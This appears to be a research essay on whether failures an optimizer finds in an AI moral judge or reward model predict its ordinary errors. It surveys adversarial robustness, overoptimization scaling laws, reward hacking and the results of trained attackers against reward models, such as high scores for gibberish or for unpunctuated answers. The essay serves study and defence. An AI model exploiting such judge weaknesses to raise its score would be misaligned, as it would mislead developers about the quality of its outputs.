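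Training models to resist attacks did help on some tests. One test used neighbouring frames of a video, which look nearly identical to people, and scored each model on the frame where it did worst. Models trained to resist attacks beat expectations by an average of 6.7 percentage points on one video set and 4.9 on another. But the training had reduced their accuracy so much that the ResNet-50 versions were on average still less accurate on these frames than a standard ResNet-50. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, one model trained to resist attacks beat expectations by 22.7 points. The video result makes sense because neighbouring frames differ only slightly, as do an image and an attacker's altered copy of it. A judge that resists small edits may likewise be more consistent across trivial rewordings without being any better on an unfamiliar kind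 of case.

These models are from 2020 or earlier. Taori and colleagues say that a separate study of 40 models, published at about the same time by Djolonga and colleagues, reached similar conclusions. They also cite work by Belinkov and Bisk, which found that robustness to artificial one-word substitutions gave language models only limited robustness to natural ones. Language models are closer to a moral judge than models that classify photographs are.

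ImageNet-A shows that a search can select unrepresentative errors without altering any inputs. The dataset consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, selected from a large number of downloaded images. Models less accurate than that ResNet-50 scored close to chance on them, but among more accurate models, each additional point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. The photographs were hard largely because of one model's particular mistakes, which later models soon stopped making. Cases that today's judge gets wrong may similarly become easy for its successor, even if the successor's overall error rate is only slightly lower.

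### What attackers and ordinary users would do

Gilmer and colleagues criticised research on tiny perturbations from the standpoint of security. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make changes that people couldn't detect, and found no compelling example. It is much easier to knock over a stop sign than to alter it to fool self-driving cars, an attack researchers often mentioned, and signs also blow over in the wind. If people who want to cause errors wouldn't bother with such inputs, we have even less reason to expect them from ordinary users.

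Robustness to one kind of search may not carry over to another either. The strongest defence at the time for a set of handwritten digits withstood every attempt to break it with small changes to the pixels. Gilmer and colleagues instead altered the background around the digits, leaving the digits legible, and the defended model got every image wrong. They also drew a line across each digit at a random angle, and half the time six tries or fewer fooled the model. Robustness to small pixel changes therefore seems mostly unrelated to robustness to real-world changes.

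They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the classifier will get an ordinary input wrong. Its success rate is the ordinary error rate, so it is the only attack whose results directly estimate P(E), provided the test set resembles deployment. Many of the defences they reviewed made this attack more likely to succeed, because training the model to resist small perturbations had raised its error rate on unaltered data.

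Goodfellow disagreed with part of this. He argued that a standard test set often doesn't reflect deployment conditions, and that developers should choose between models by estimating those conditions, including how often an attacker will be present. In one comparison he cites, a defended model was worth choosing only if attackers using a particular method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn this kind of reasoning into a simple formula. Let A be the accuracy of a normal model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds, while the robust model makes mistakes on attacks only as often as it does on anything else. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

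(1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + z, and therefore z = pA.

If a normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth choosing, a break-even loss of 0.95 percentage points. This threshold does not account for training, which can take a hundred or even a thousand times more computation for the robust model. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies have no immediate need for robust models, except when attacks are frequent or a successful attack does far more damage than a normal error.

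If nobody attacks the judge, p is 0 and any loss of accuracy is too much. But this argument depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm they do, and it would hold even if the failures found by search and ordinary failures had the same cause. The evidence on our question is z, the accuracy that robust models lose on natural data. If removing the failures found by search also removed ordinary ones, we might expect robust models to be more accurate on natural data, making z negative. Raff and colleagues report that robust models are usually less accurate, because they give up weak signals that help on average.

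A search can correctly predict an error even if training the judge to avoid that error makes it less accurate overall. Suppose a developer trains the care-home judge to ignore calm wording. It may now catch the memo, but it will also lose a cue that gave the right answer for about 90% of routine office correspondence, so its overall error rate could rise.

### Compiler bugs in real programs

In software testing, researchers have traced individual failures found by search into real programs. A compiler translates code into instructions a machine can run. A fuzzer tests the compiler by generating many artificial programs and checking whether the compiled versions behave as they should. The blog post *How useful are automatically generated compiler tests?* (2020), from Shape of Code, notes that these programs are very different from what people write and exercise parts of the compiler that human-written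 code seldom needs.

In *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs*, Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied 27 fixed bugs that fuzzers had found in Clang/LLVM, a widely used compiler. Each bug could make the compiler silently produce the wrong instructions. They compiled 309 software packages, totaling more than ten million lines of code, with the compiler versions from just before and just after each fix.

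For each of the 27 bugs, at least one package made the compiler run the code that the fix had changed. Twelve of the bugs changed the compiled program for at least one package, but usually only a tiny part of it. The packages' own tests then revealed a single failure, in zsh, a command-line program. Surprised by this, Marcozzi and colleagues repeated the analysis on SQLite, a database with unusually thorough tests, and found one more failure. The bug had affected the code that ran the test, not SQLite itself. They also inspected a sample of the other changes by hand. Many could not affect what the program did, and the rest would cause an error only in very specific circumstances.

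The two test failures from 27 fuzzer-found bugs support the view less strongly than they seem to, because bugs found in ordinary use were no more likely to affect other programs. Marcozzi and colleagues also examined ten bugs that users had reported after running into them while compiling real applications. Only two of these changed any of the 309 packages, and they caused a single test failure.

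The probable reason is that Clang/LLVM is mature. Its developers test it constantly and many people use it, so someone probably reported the common bugs early, and those that remain are rare however people find them. The small number of failures is therefore due more to the compiler than to searching. A moral judge's remaining errors are unlikely to be so rare. Delphi disagreed with crowdworkers on about 7% of held-out examples, and a user who gets a bad verdict may never learn that it was bad, whereas a crash is hard to miss. The study also compared only 27 bugs from one source with ten from the other, too few to detect a modest difference.

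### When something pushes inputs towards the error

All of this evidence comes from noise, photographs and code. Moral text differs from these, and the differences could support either view. An algorithm that adjusts pixels can produce pictures no camera would take, but a language model that rewrites a description of wrongdoing will tend to produce sentences a person might write, so the failures it finds may be much closer to ordinary ones. The results therefore give us good reason to doubt that failures like the string predict ordinary errors, but less reason to doubt it of failures like the memo.

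The view also assumes that inputs arrive without regard to the judge's verdicts. But people and programs that want the judge's approval lean towards its errors, unlike random noise or a photographer. Suppose the care-home manager must get each notice past the judge before sending it. When the judge marks a blunt draft "wrong", he softens it and tries again until one passes. He isn't trying to fool a classifier and may not even know that there is one, but his drafts will still move towards whatever wording the judge approves of.

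Random changes to an input can cause frequent errors even when they are biased only slightly toward an attack. In Rossolini's experiments on ResNet-50, the DN attack's average risk reached 25% at a κ of 26, where the cosine between the noisy changes and the attack was only about 0.07. Such a change would look almost entirely like noise, but in so many dimensions a small, consistent bias adds up while the random part mostly cancels out. If some process in deployment pushed inputs toward the attack this much, errors that plain noise would almost never cause could become common.

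Gilmer and colleagues describe adversarial examples as an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it. Goodhart's law also applies when a judge's score is used to select a chatbot's answers or train another model, even if no one is attacking the judge.

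## The view that it depends on how strongly the judge is optimized against in use

People can search for a judge's mistakes without meaning to. Suppose a website tries out thousands of headlines and keeps the ones that attract the most readers. If false headlines attract more readers than true ones, this procedure will find false headlines about as well as someone deliberately looking for them would, even though the editors only want readers. The same thing can happen when a process generates many texts and keeps those that a moral judge scores highly. Because it selects only by score, it keeps texts that the judge is wrong about along with texts that people would approve of.

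On the third view, how well the failures an optimizer finds predict ordinary errors depends on the optimization pressure on the judge in use. That pressure is how strongly some process selects texts because the judge scores them well. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), an essay on the web forum LessWrong, Zack M. Davis considers a function that an AI system uses to judge whether an action looks good. Davis argues that even if the function is almost never wrong about inputs that arise naturally, it isn't safe to let it guide an enormous search, which could turn up highly optimized inputs that the function handles very differently.

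The main uses of a moral judge put it under different amounts of optimization pressure. Someone who asks an adviser about a dilemma just once applies almost none, while someone who keeps rewording the question until they like the answer applies some. A filter that picks among several candidate sentences applies more, and training usually applies the most. The error set E is the same in all these cases, but P differs, so a failure found by search could be irrelevant to the adviser and still be a good reason to expect errors in training.

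### One wrong top score in a thousand

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest kind of selection: a model generates n outputs, and the system keeps the one the judge scores highest. Suppose that one output in 1,000 is something people would condemn but the judge gives its top score, and that no acceptable output scores as high. Best-of-n returns a wrong output whenever at least one of the n is of this kind, which happens with probability

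1 − 0.999ⁿ.

A second quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far selection has moved the outputs from what the model would have produced by itself. It is the average, over the selected outputs, of the logarithm of the factor by which selection changed each output's probability. It is unrelated to the divergences between judge and people that make up E. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, and the usual formula for best-of-n is ln n − (n−1)/n.

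| Outputs to choose from (n) | Chance of returning a wrong output | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.84 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.91 |

The judge is equally good in every row. A developer who tested it on a sample of unselected outputs would measure an error rate of 0.1%, but the rate in use would be more than 600 times higher if the system kept the output the judge rated highest out of 1,000. A search that found an output the judge gets wrong would therefore be a poor guide to ordinary use in the first row but a good one in the last.

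The figures depend on the wrong outputs outscoring all the right ones. Suppose instead that another 1% of outputs rightly get the top score, and that the system breaks ties at random. Then only one in eleven top-scoring outputs is wrong, so the chance of returning a wrong one can't exceed about 9%, however large n is.

Very rare failures also stay rare under best-of-n. It can only return one of the n outputs it samples, so it multiplies the probability of any given failure by at most n. A failure that occurs in one output in a billion would occur in at most one in a million best-of-1,000 selections.

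Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula gives only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, selection can't move it further than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when n is small enough that the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice. It is nearly exact in the example above. Even if all the wrong outputs were the same text, and all the others different, the true value at n = 1,000 would be 5.88.

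### A true score that rises and then falls

A judge's scores are usually only partly wrong, and selecting outputs with high scores favors both good qualities and the judge's errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the balance between the two changes as selection gets stronger. Asking people to rate so many outputs would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. Then they optimized outputs for a smaller model's score and recorded how the large model scored them.

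The smaller model's score kept rising as the optimization grew stronger. The true score, meaning the large model's, rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score under best-of-n closely followed

G(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. Since d is a square root, a system whose selections are best at 2 nats would have lost the whole gain by 8. For reinforcement learning, which gradually changes a model so that its outputs score higher, the curve was d(α − β ln d). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions with n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

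The KL divergence at which optimization becomes dangerous varies. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same score, and the true score held up better when the reward model was larger. The experiments used models of GPT-3's generation and left out any gap between what raters choose and what they really want. That gap might be a large part of the problem for a moral judge.

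Some of the shortfall is unavoidable even under mild selection. Suppose that a judge's score is the true value plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. Outputs that score s above average then have a true value that is above average by only

s · Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(noise)).

If the noise in the judge's scores varies as much as the true value, half of any apparent gain is real. This effect, called regressional Goodhart, makes the scores too optimistic, but stronger selection still gives better outputs, so it can't explain why the true score eventually fell.

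Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which strong selection pushes outputs beyond the range of the judge's training data, where a cue that used to be reliable no longer is. In their example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to score them higher and keeps doing so when they are far too long. Calm wording might fail as a cue in the same way, since the writer of a notice made up entirely of phrases like "dosage variance" may well be hiding something.

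Mild selection therefore mostly lets through more of the errors that a sample of ordinary outputs would already contain. Strong selection may also bring out kinds of error that the sample lacks, and a search that goes beyond the training data has a better chance of finding these in advance. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for a model capable of manipulating its judge. They didn't think their own models could do this.

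Later researchers found the same rise and fall in other settings, even when a language model is trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality in this setting and found that the formula for reinforcement learning still fitted, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

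Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much selection a reward model can bear given the data it learned from. In their theory, the gain in true score is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true scores, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes ln(1 + 2pM), this limit stops rising, and further selection risks doing harm. They tested the theory with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on its preferences, and n up to 8,192. As M grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak true score rose in line with √(ln M), which accounted for about 95% to 99% of the variation. (In some of the tests, ln M fitted about as well.)

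Doubling n adds about 0.69 nats, and doubling M raises the limit on useful selection by about the same amount. A developer who wants to choose among twice as many outputs would therefore need at least twice as much preference data. The theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. That is too pessimistic for a model that generalizes, so I trust the general form of the law more than any limit calculated from it.

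### Failures that selection can't reach

Some failures found by search are so improbable that no realistic amount of selection would produce them. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ran an automated search for text that the reward model Starling 7B would score highly. The search took about eight hours on one graphics processor. The best text it found had a natural log probability of about −1,340 under an ordinary chat model, so best-of-n would need roughly 10⁵⁸² outputs to have a good chance of including it.

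Reinforcement learning can reach outputs that the original model would practically never produce, because it changes the model itself. But developers usually penalize KL divergence from the original model, and the penalty for producing such text outweighs the gain in score. Kwa and colleagues calculated that a model that produced the text 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the original, further than with best-of-60,000 sampling, and would raise its average score by less than 0.03.

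The trade-off between the score and the KL penalty would change if a text had an enormous score. Kwa and colleagues proved that if a judge's errors are heavy-tailed (huge overestimates are not extremely rare), a model can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from the original model and without being any better than before. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, relaxing the KL penalty keeps improving the true value. Starling's scores on 16,000 outputs from a chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of the true value.

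The string resembles the text they found, but the memo does not. If the care home asked a language model for 16 drafts of its notice and sent the one the judge scored highest, several drafts would probably contain phrases like "dosage variance", and the judge might well favor one of those. We learn little about this use of the judge from a search that finds only improbable strings, however strong the search is.

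### A trained attacker and an over-optimized model

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compared deliberate search with training pressure on the same reward models. In the main setup, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied preferences in place of people, and 8-billion-parameter reward models learned from them.

For the search, they used reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker. It wrote an answer y to a prompt x, and two reward models scored the answer: the target, R₁, and a second model, R₂, which had seen the same training data in a different order. The attacker's reward was

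R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x), and R₁(x, y) − C otherwise.

Here T(x) is the average score the target gives to ordinary answers to the prompt, λ is a weight that is usually above 1, and C is a constant that keeps the second case worse than the first. The attacker had to get an above-average score from the target, and once it did, its reward rose as the second model's score for the answer fell. This required no human labels, because strong disagreement between two models this similar is a sign that the answer is both strange and bad.

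To apply the training pressure, Bukharin and colleagues optimized a language model against the target in the normal way, but for 150 steps, three times as many as gave the best results. An answer from either model counted as a success if the target scored it higher than an ordinary answer and the stand-in for people scored it lower. A stricter test required the target to score the answer above average and the stand-in to score it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. They also attacked three leading reward models, and human raters judged 50 pairs for each method. The table includes TextFooler, an older attack that replaces words with synonyms.

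| Reward model attacked | TextFooler | Over-optimized model | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, standard test | 18.8% | 7.6% | 100% |
| 8B model, strict test | 0% | 1.3% | 100% |
| Skywork-Gemma 27B, human raters | 19.6% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B, human raters | 13.2% | 23.6% | 83.0% |
| Nemotron 340B, human raters | 17.9% | 17.7% | 78.9% |

On the 8B model, the attacker made four attempts at each prompt, and the researchers kept the one that caused the most disagreement. This advantage can't explain much of the gap, because four independent attempts with a 1.3% chance each would succeed only about 5% of the time.

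The failures also differed in kind. The over-optimized model's answers to the 8B model's prompts were often good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. The attacker found that Skywork-Gemma gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to answers without punctuation. Few of these attacks worked on other models. Someone who used the attacker's results to predict how a reward model would fail in normal training would have been wrong about both the kind of failure and its frequency.

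A further result supports the same conclusion. Disagreement between the two reward models was a good sign of a bad answer among the attacker's answers, where its correlation with the true score was −0.70. On ordinary answers the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement was practically useless for telling good answers from bad ones.

### Repairing what the attacker found

Despite these differences, fixing the failures the attacker found helped normal training considerably. Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 of the attacker's answers with ordinary answers, labeled the ordinary ones as better, and added the pairs to the original data. They trained a new reward model from scratch on this data, attacked it, and repeated the repair. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

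Bukharin and colleagues then optimized language models against the repaired reward model. In the setup with real preference data, the language model stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with a normal reward model. They describe this as training for three times as long without reward hacking, where a model's score rises through shortcuts that don't improve its outputs. Other models, not people, judged the quality, and the method took three times as much computation as normal training.

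The repair improved little else. In the setup with the stand-in for people, the best quality reached in training rose only slightly. On RewardBench, an earlier version of the RewardBench2 test, the score rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. A developer who looked only at such a test would have missed most of the benefit, which appeared only under optimization pressure.

Deliberate search found far more failures than training pressure did, but repairing them delayed the failure that training pressure causes. One explanation is that the over-optimized model was moving towards the same errors the attacker found, but had gone only a little of the way. Another is that a reward model that scores gibberish above average is insensitive to quality in some more general way, which also leads it to reward excessive formatting. In either case, the two kinds of failure would share a cause even though they look different.

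Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, obtained a similar but weaker result with other attacks. They studied reward models and the models that search engines use to find and rank passages, all of which score texts. Some attacks inserted an unrelated sentence into a good text and succeeded if its score went up. The rest made up to 512 rounds of small edits, such as swapping characters or replacing words, and succeeded if a worse text outscored a better one.

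Training reward models on a mixture of such attacks cut the success rate of simple character and word edits from 93.3% to 62.7%, and that of inserted sentences from 2.33% to 0.03%. The training did not include replacements suggested by a second language model. These still succeeded 97.0% of the time, down from 99.3%, but needed an average of 83 steps instead of 49.

Tamber and colleagues then optimized an 8-billion-parameter language model against reward models with and without this training. With the more robust reward model, the language model stayed closer to its starting point and did slightly better in comparisons judged by another language model. It won 46.3% and lost 42.6% under a weak KL penalty, and won 46.1% and lost 39.9% under a stronger one. The most heavily trained reward model also produced a better language model than the normal one, even though its loss on ordinary held-out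 data was worse. This supports the idea that robustness to search matters more when something optimizes against the judge, but the study didn't measure how long training could continue before reward hacking began.

### Shared cause or general regularization

Training on any strange answers labeled as bad might help the judge as much as training on the failures the attacker found. The added answers may act as regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. They might make the judge less likely to give high scores to unfamiliar text.

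Some evidence favors this explanation. Bukharin and colleagues compared their method with RRM, which trains the reward model to reject random answers taken from other prompts. These answers never fooled the reward model, so they weren't failures, but RRM still did well against reward hacking. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also reports less reward hacking without using failures found by search. Its method changes how the reward model generalizes and adds a penalty on the distribution of the trained model's outputs. In Tamber and colleagues' experiments, each kind of robustness training lowered the reward model's loss on ordinary held-out data, from 0.184 to between 0.171 and 0.176. Even training on paraphrases lowered it, though this gave little protection against attacks. But they chose each method's strength largely to minimize this loss, so some reduction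 was to be expected.

Other results suggest that the particular failures matter. Training with the attacker's answers was much more stable than training with RRM, although RRM added at least twice as many examples as the original dataset and the attacker supplied only about 1,000 per round. Tamber and colleagues also found that protection against one kind of attack often didn't carry over to others, whereas general regularization should protect against most attacks to some extent. Training reward models with small shifts to the numbers that represent each word made them more resistant to edits but not to inserted sentences, though training them on inserted sentences did help against edits.

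A third possibility, which Wei Dai suggests in a comment on Davis's essay, is that adversarial training only removes particular symptoms. Dai adds that the method needs a description of what the attacker may do and correct labels for what it finds. Bukharin and colleagues could get labels without extra work, since an answer full of gibberish is almost certainly worse than a normal one. A reworded account of the overdose would be harder to label, because the new wording might change what people think of the act.

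Retraining a reward model on attacks that succeeded against a different one could separate these explanations. The attacks would be as strange as the model's own failures, but the model would already score most of them correctly, because such attacks seldom transfer. If training on them delayed reward hacking as much as training on its own failures did, general regularization would be the better explanation. None of these studies made that comparison.

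A developer who only wants the judge to withstand more training can use the attacker's results without knowing why retraining on them helps, but the reason matters a great deal for prediction. If the benefit comes from general regularization, retraining the care-home judge on the string might delay a model from learning to write like the memo, but nobody could have predicted the memo from the string.

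## Whether a searched failure is a moral error

The classifier that mistook a cat for guacamole was clearly wrong, because people still saw a cat. But a strange moral case may have no agreed correct answer. If the judge returns "acceptable" and most raters answer "wrong", the raters may still be divided, and the judge may have given the less popular of two defensible answers. A developer who counted such cases as errors would expect similar errors in ordinary use, but might find only more questions on which people disagree.

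### Why search tends to find disputed cases

Suppose the care-home manager does tell the family about the overdose, but after a delay. Almost everyone accepts the delay if he waits an hour for a doctor to confirm the dose, and almost everyone condemns it if he waits three weeks, until the inspectors have left. Opinion shifts gradually in between, splitting evenly at, say, two days. The judge learned from people's verdicts, so its verdict probably changes nearby, perhaps at three days. An optimizer that starts from the three-week version and shortens the delay until the judge approves will stop just short of three days. Perhaps 60% of people still condemn the manager at that point, so the judge disagrees with the majority but agrees with the other 40%.

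A search for the smallest change that reverses a judge's verdict stops at the judge's decision boundary. In a good judge, that boundary lies close to the cases people disagree about, so the better the judge, the more of its searched failures will be such cases. A wider search can instead reach cases so odd that people have no settled view of them.

Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people can disagree on most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. Of the 69 papers they surveyed, 52 compared models' answers with some reference standard, and only 10 considered whether an answer fell within an acceptable range. They also warn that combining many people's judgments can produce an inconsistent set. Three raters might agree that the delay was wrong only if the manager meant to mislead the family and the family had a right to know at once. The first rater believes both conditions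 hold, the second believes only that he meant to mislead them, and the third believes only that they had a right to know. A majority then accepts each condition, but a majority also says that the delay wasn't wrong. Any consistent judge must therefore differ from the majority on at least one of the three questions, and an optimizer looking for such cases could find these "failures".

### Counting failures when raters disagree

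A judge that labels an act "wrong" has clearly diverged from people if 95 out of 100 raters call the act acceptable, but not if only 55 do.

In the earlier notation, with "acceptable" as 1 and "wrong" as 0, H(x) is 0.55 for the first act. The verdict "wrong" is 0.55 away from H(x), and "acceptable" is only slightly closer, at 0.45. When H(x) is 0.95, the distances are 0.95 and 0.05. Counting a failure only when more than 80% of raters oppose the judge means setting the tolerance τ at 0.8.

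The number of failures depends heavily on this threshold. In the invented example below, the same search runs on two judges, and 100 raters label every case it returns.

| Share of raters who must oppose the judge | Failures of judge A | Failures of judge B |
|---|---|---|
| over 50% | 200 | 120 |
| over 60% | 110 | 90 |
| over 70% | 60 | 70 |
| over 80% | 30 | 50 |
| over 90% | 12 | 30 |

Judge A has many more failures than judge B by simple majority, but fewer with a threshold of 70% or more, because most of A's failures are disputed cases. The threshold therefore affects the ranking of judges as well as the number of failures.

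No agreement threshold is obviously right, but researchers can choose one before they search and apply it to ordinary failures too. A test set that leaves out disputed examples, as ETHICS does, in effect uses a high threshold. Comparing errors on ETHICS with searched failures counted by simple majority would therefore make the two kinds of failure look more different than they are.

Using only a few raters can also make a contested case look like a clear error. If people in general split 55 to 45, a majority of five randomly chosen raters will favor the less common verdict 41% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for a 95 to 5 split. A search can select for these chance results. Suppose it returns 1,000 cases on which people split 55 to 45 and the judge agrees with the 45. All five raters will happen to oppose the judge in about 50 of them, and these will look like its clearest errors. Asking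 five new raters about each of those 50 would reveal disagreement in nearly all of them, since only two or three would again be unanimous against the judge.

### Trolley problems and real mice

Even if raters agree about a contrived case, their verdict may not show what they would think or do in a real one. Moral psychologists have debated this question about sacrificial dilemmas, in which the only way to save a group of people is to harm someone else. The best-known examples are the trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person (the switch case) or pushes a man off a footbridge to stop it (the footbridge case). Philosophers devised such cases to test moral principles, and searching for a case that a principle gets wrong resembles adversarial search.

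Psychologists later used the same cases in experiments. Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014), in *Revisiting External Validity*, counted 65 original studies that had done so since 2000, and questioned whether the results would hold for ordinary moral situations. They thought trolley problems were unrealistic in three ways: people don't take them seriously, the events are unlike anything in daily life, and the cases may not prompt the thinking that real moral situations do. In particular, they argued that implausible scenarios weaken the usual link between judging an act immoral and reproaching whoever did it.

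Bauman and colleagues surveyed undergraduates, 63% of whom reported laughing at least a little at the footbridge case and 33% at the switch case. Laughter suggests that the students were partly disengaged, though it doesn't show that they would have answered a serious case differently. Bauman and colleagues wanted psychologists to keep using sacrificial dilemmas but recognise their limits and use other material too. The same caution applies to a searched failure like the really awesome giraffe, where some raters might be responding to the joke as much as to the theft.

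Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, compared hypothetical answers with a real choice. Students first rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one person in each of ten hypothetical dilemmas. One to two weeks later, 192 of them came individually to a laboratory with an electroshock machine, a cage of five mice and a cage with one mouse. An experimenter told them that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards. Another 83 students rated the same ten dilemmas, then read a description of the mouse experiment and said whether they would press the button.

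Among students who only read about the mice, 34% chose not to press the button, compared with 16% of those who faced real mice. Students' ratings of the ten dilemmas predicted the hypothetical choice, with an odds ratio of 2.14 (1 would mean no relation). For the real choice, the odds ratio was 1.35 and not statistically significant. The ratings did predict how much students doubted their real decision and how uncomfortable they felt about it. On average, students in the laboratory were 55% sure that no shock would follow, which might have made pressing the button easier. However, leaving out the most sceptical students didn't change the results.

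Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly. They tested the difference between the two associations and found that it wasn't significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted this in their reply to critics, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, but added that their study had less than a 50% chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference. It therefore remains open whether the ten dilemmas predict hypothetical choices better than real ones. The objection doesn't affect the difference between 34% and 16%.

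Other replies concerned what such dilemmas are for. Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, argued that the dilemmas are mainly for studying processes within people, such as whatever makes them respond differently to the switch and footbridge cases, rather than differences between people. They also combined the students' ratings for and against sacrifice into one score, and its relation to the real choice was marginally significant. Bostyn and Roets objected to the combined score on statistical grounds. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019), in *What Is the Right Question for Moral Psychology to Answer?*, replied that few people ever face a trolley problem but nearly everyone judges people who make such decisions, and that hypothetical cases are suitable for studying those judgments.

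This last reply is the most relevant to a moral judge. Developers train a judge on people's verdicts, not their conduct, and a student might press the button while thinking it wrong. The mouse experiment therefore doesn't show that raters' verdicts are the wrong reference, but it does limit what we can infer from a judge's verdicts on contrived cases. A judge that matches raters on every written dilemma may still poorly predict what they would do in a real one. We also need further evidence before concluding that a judge that disagrees with raters about a puzzle an optimizer invented would disagree with them about a real event.

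### When nobody picks out the relevant facts

Snoswell and colleagues say the usual practice of picking out the relevant facts in advance is like doing 99% of the work for the model and then testing it on the last 1%. Their survey didn't test any models, but all three of them also worked on a study that did, *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025). In that study, six language models and a group of lay people responded to moral cases. Raters then compared two responses at a time and chose the one that better identified the morally important features.

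On 12 cases from published research, none of the models did significantly worse than the lay people, and four did significantly better. For 12 new cases, the researchers removed morally loaded language and placed the relevant facts among irrelevant details. On these, three of the models did significantly worse than the lay people, and none did significantly better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated chance of beating a lay person's response fell from 53% to 41%. Both experiments used only the best human response to each case, which made the comparison harder for the models. The samples were also small, at 12 cases each, and the raters didn't agree very strongly. In the second experiment, an average of 73% chose the more popular response, while random choices by eight or nine raters would have given about 64%.

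More recent models seem harder to distract. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, then asked again with irrelevant material added, such as short emotional stories, extra details or old chat histories. On a measure of similarity in meaning with a maximum of 1, each model's lists with and without the additions averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, while its lists for unrelated cases averaged between 0.57 and 0.69. However, the additions often changed how many features a model listed. A model that always gave the same generic list would also have scored 1.

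The two studies also tested different abilities. The selection of the 2026 cases favored words with strong moral associations, and the additions diluted those words without removing them. Like the memo, the new cases in the 2025 study lacked such words. The 2026 result is therefore encouraging about how models handle distraction, but it doesn't show that a current model would recognize the overdose behind "dosage variance".

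Raters can miss the relevant facts too. Suppose 100 people read only the memo, and 45 call the manager's conduct acceptable because they don't realise a resident received an overdose. By the test above, a judge that also accepts the memo hasn't clearly diverged from them. If someone then explains what happened and 95 of them call the conduct wrong, the judge has diverged. The first split came from misunderstanding, not moral disagreement, so a researcher who discarded the memo as disputed would lose the kind of failure that matters in ordinary use. Raters should therefore see a plain account of the facts along with the text the judge received.

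### Gaps that turned up without a search

A judge can agree well with people on average and still do badly on one type of case, and finding that type doesn't always take an optimizer. In *Moral Orientation and Calibration*, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, Chun (2026) compared 40 language-model judges with human annotators on 3,032 social-media comments. The comments were sorted into 50 categories by the group they were about. For each category, Chun estimated how strongly each of six moral concerns, such as purity, predicted the annotators' severity ratings, then did the same for each judge's ratings. This gives two lists of six weights, R for people and C for the judge.

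Orientation measures whether the two lists have the same relative weights:

orientation = ½ (1 + R·C / (|R||C|))

Orientation is 1 if the judge's list of weights points in the same direction as people's and 0 if the two are exactly opposed. Calibration error is the root-mean-square difference between the lists. Chun calls a category an "orientation gap" when both numbers are low, meaning that the judge responds to the wrong concerns but its weights are numerically close to people's. This is possible when the weights are small. If people respond only to fairness, with a weight of 0.1, and the judge only to purity, also with a weight of 0.1, the orientation is 0.5 but the calibration error is only 0.06.

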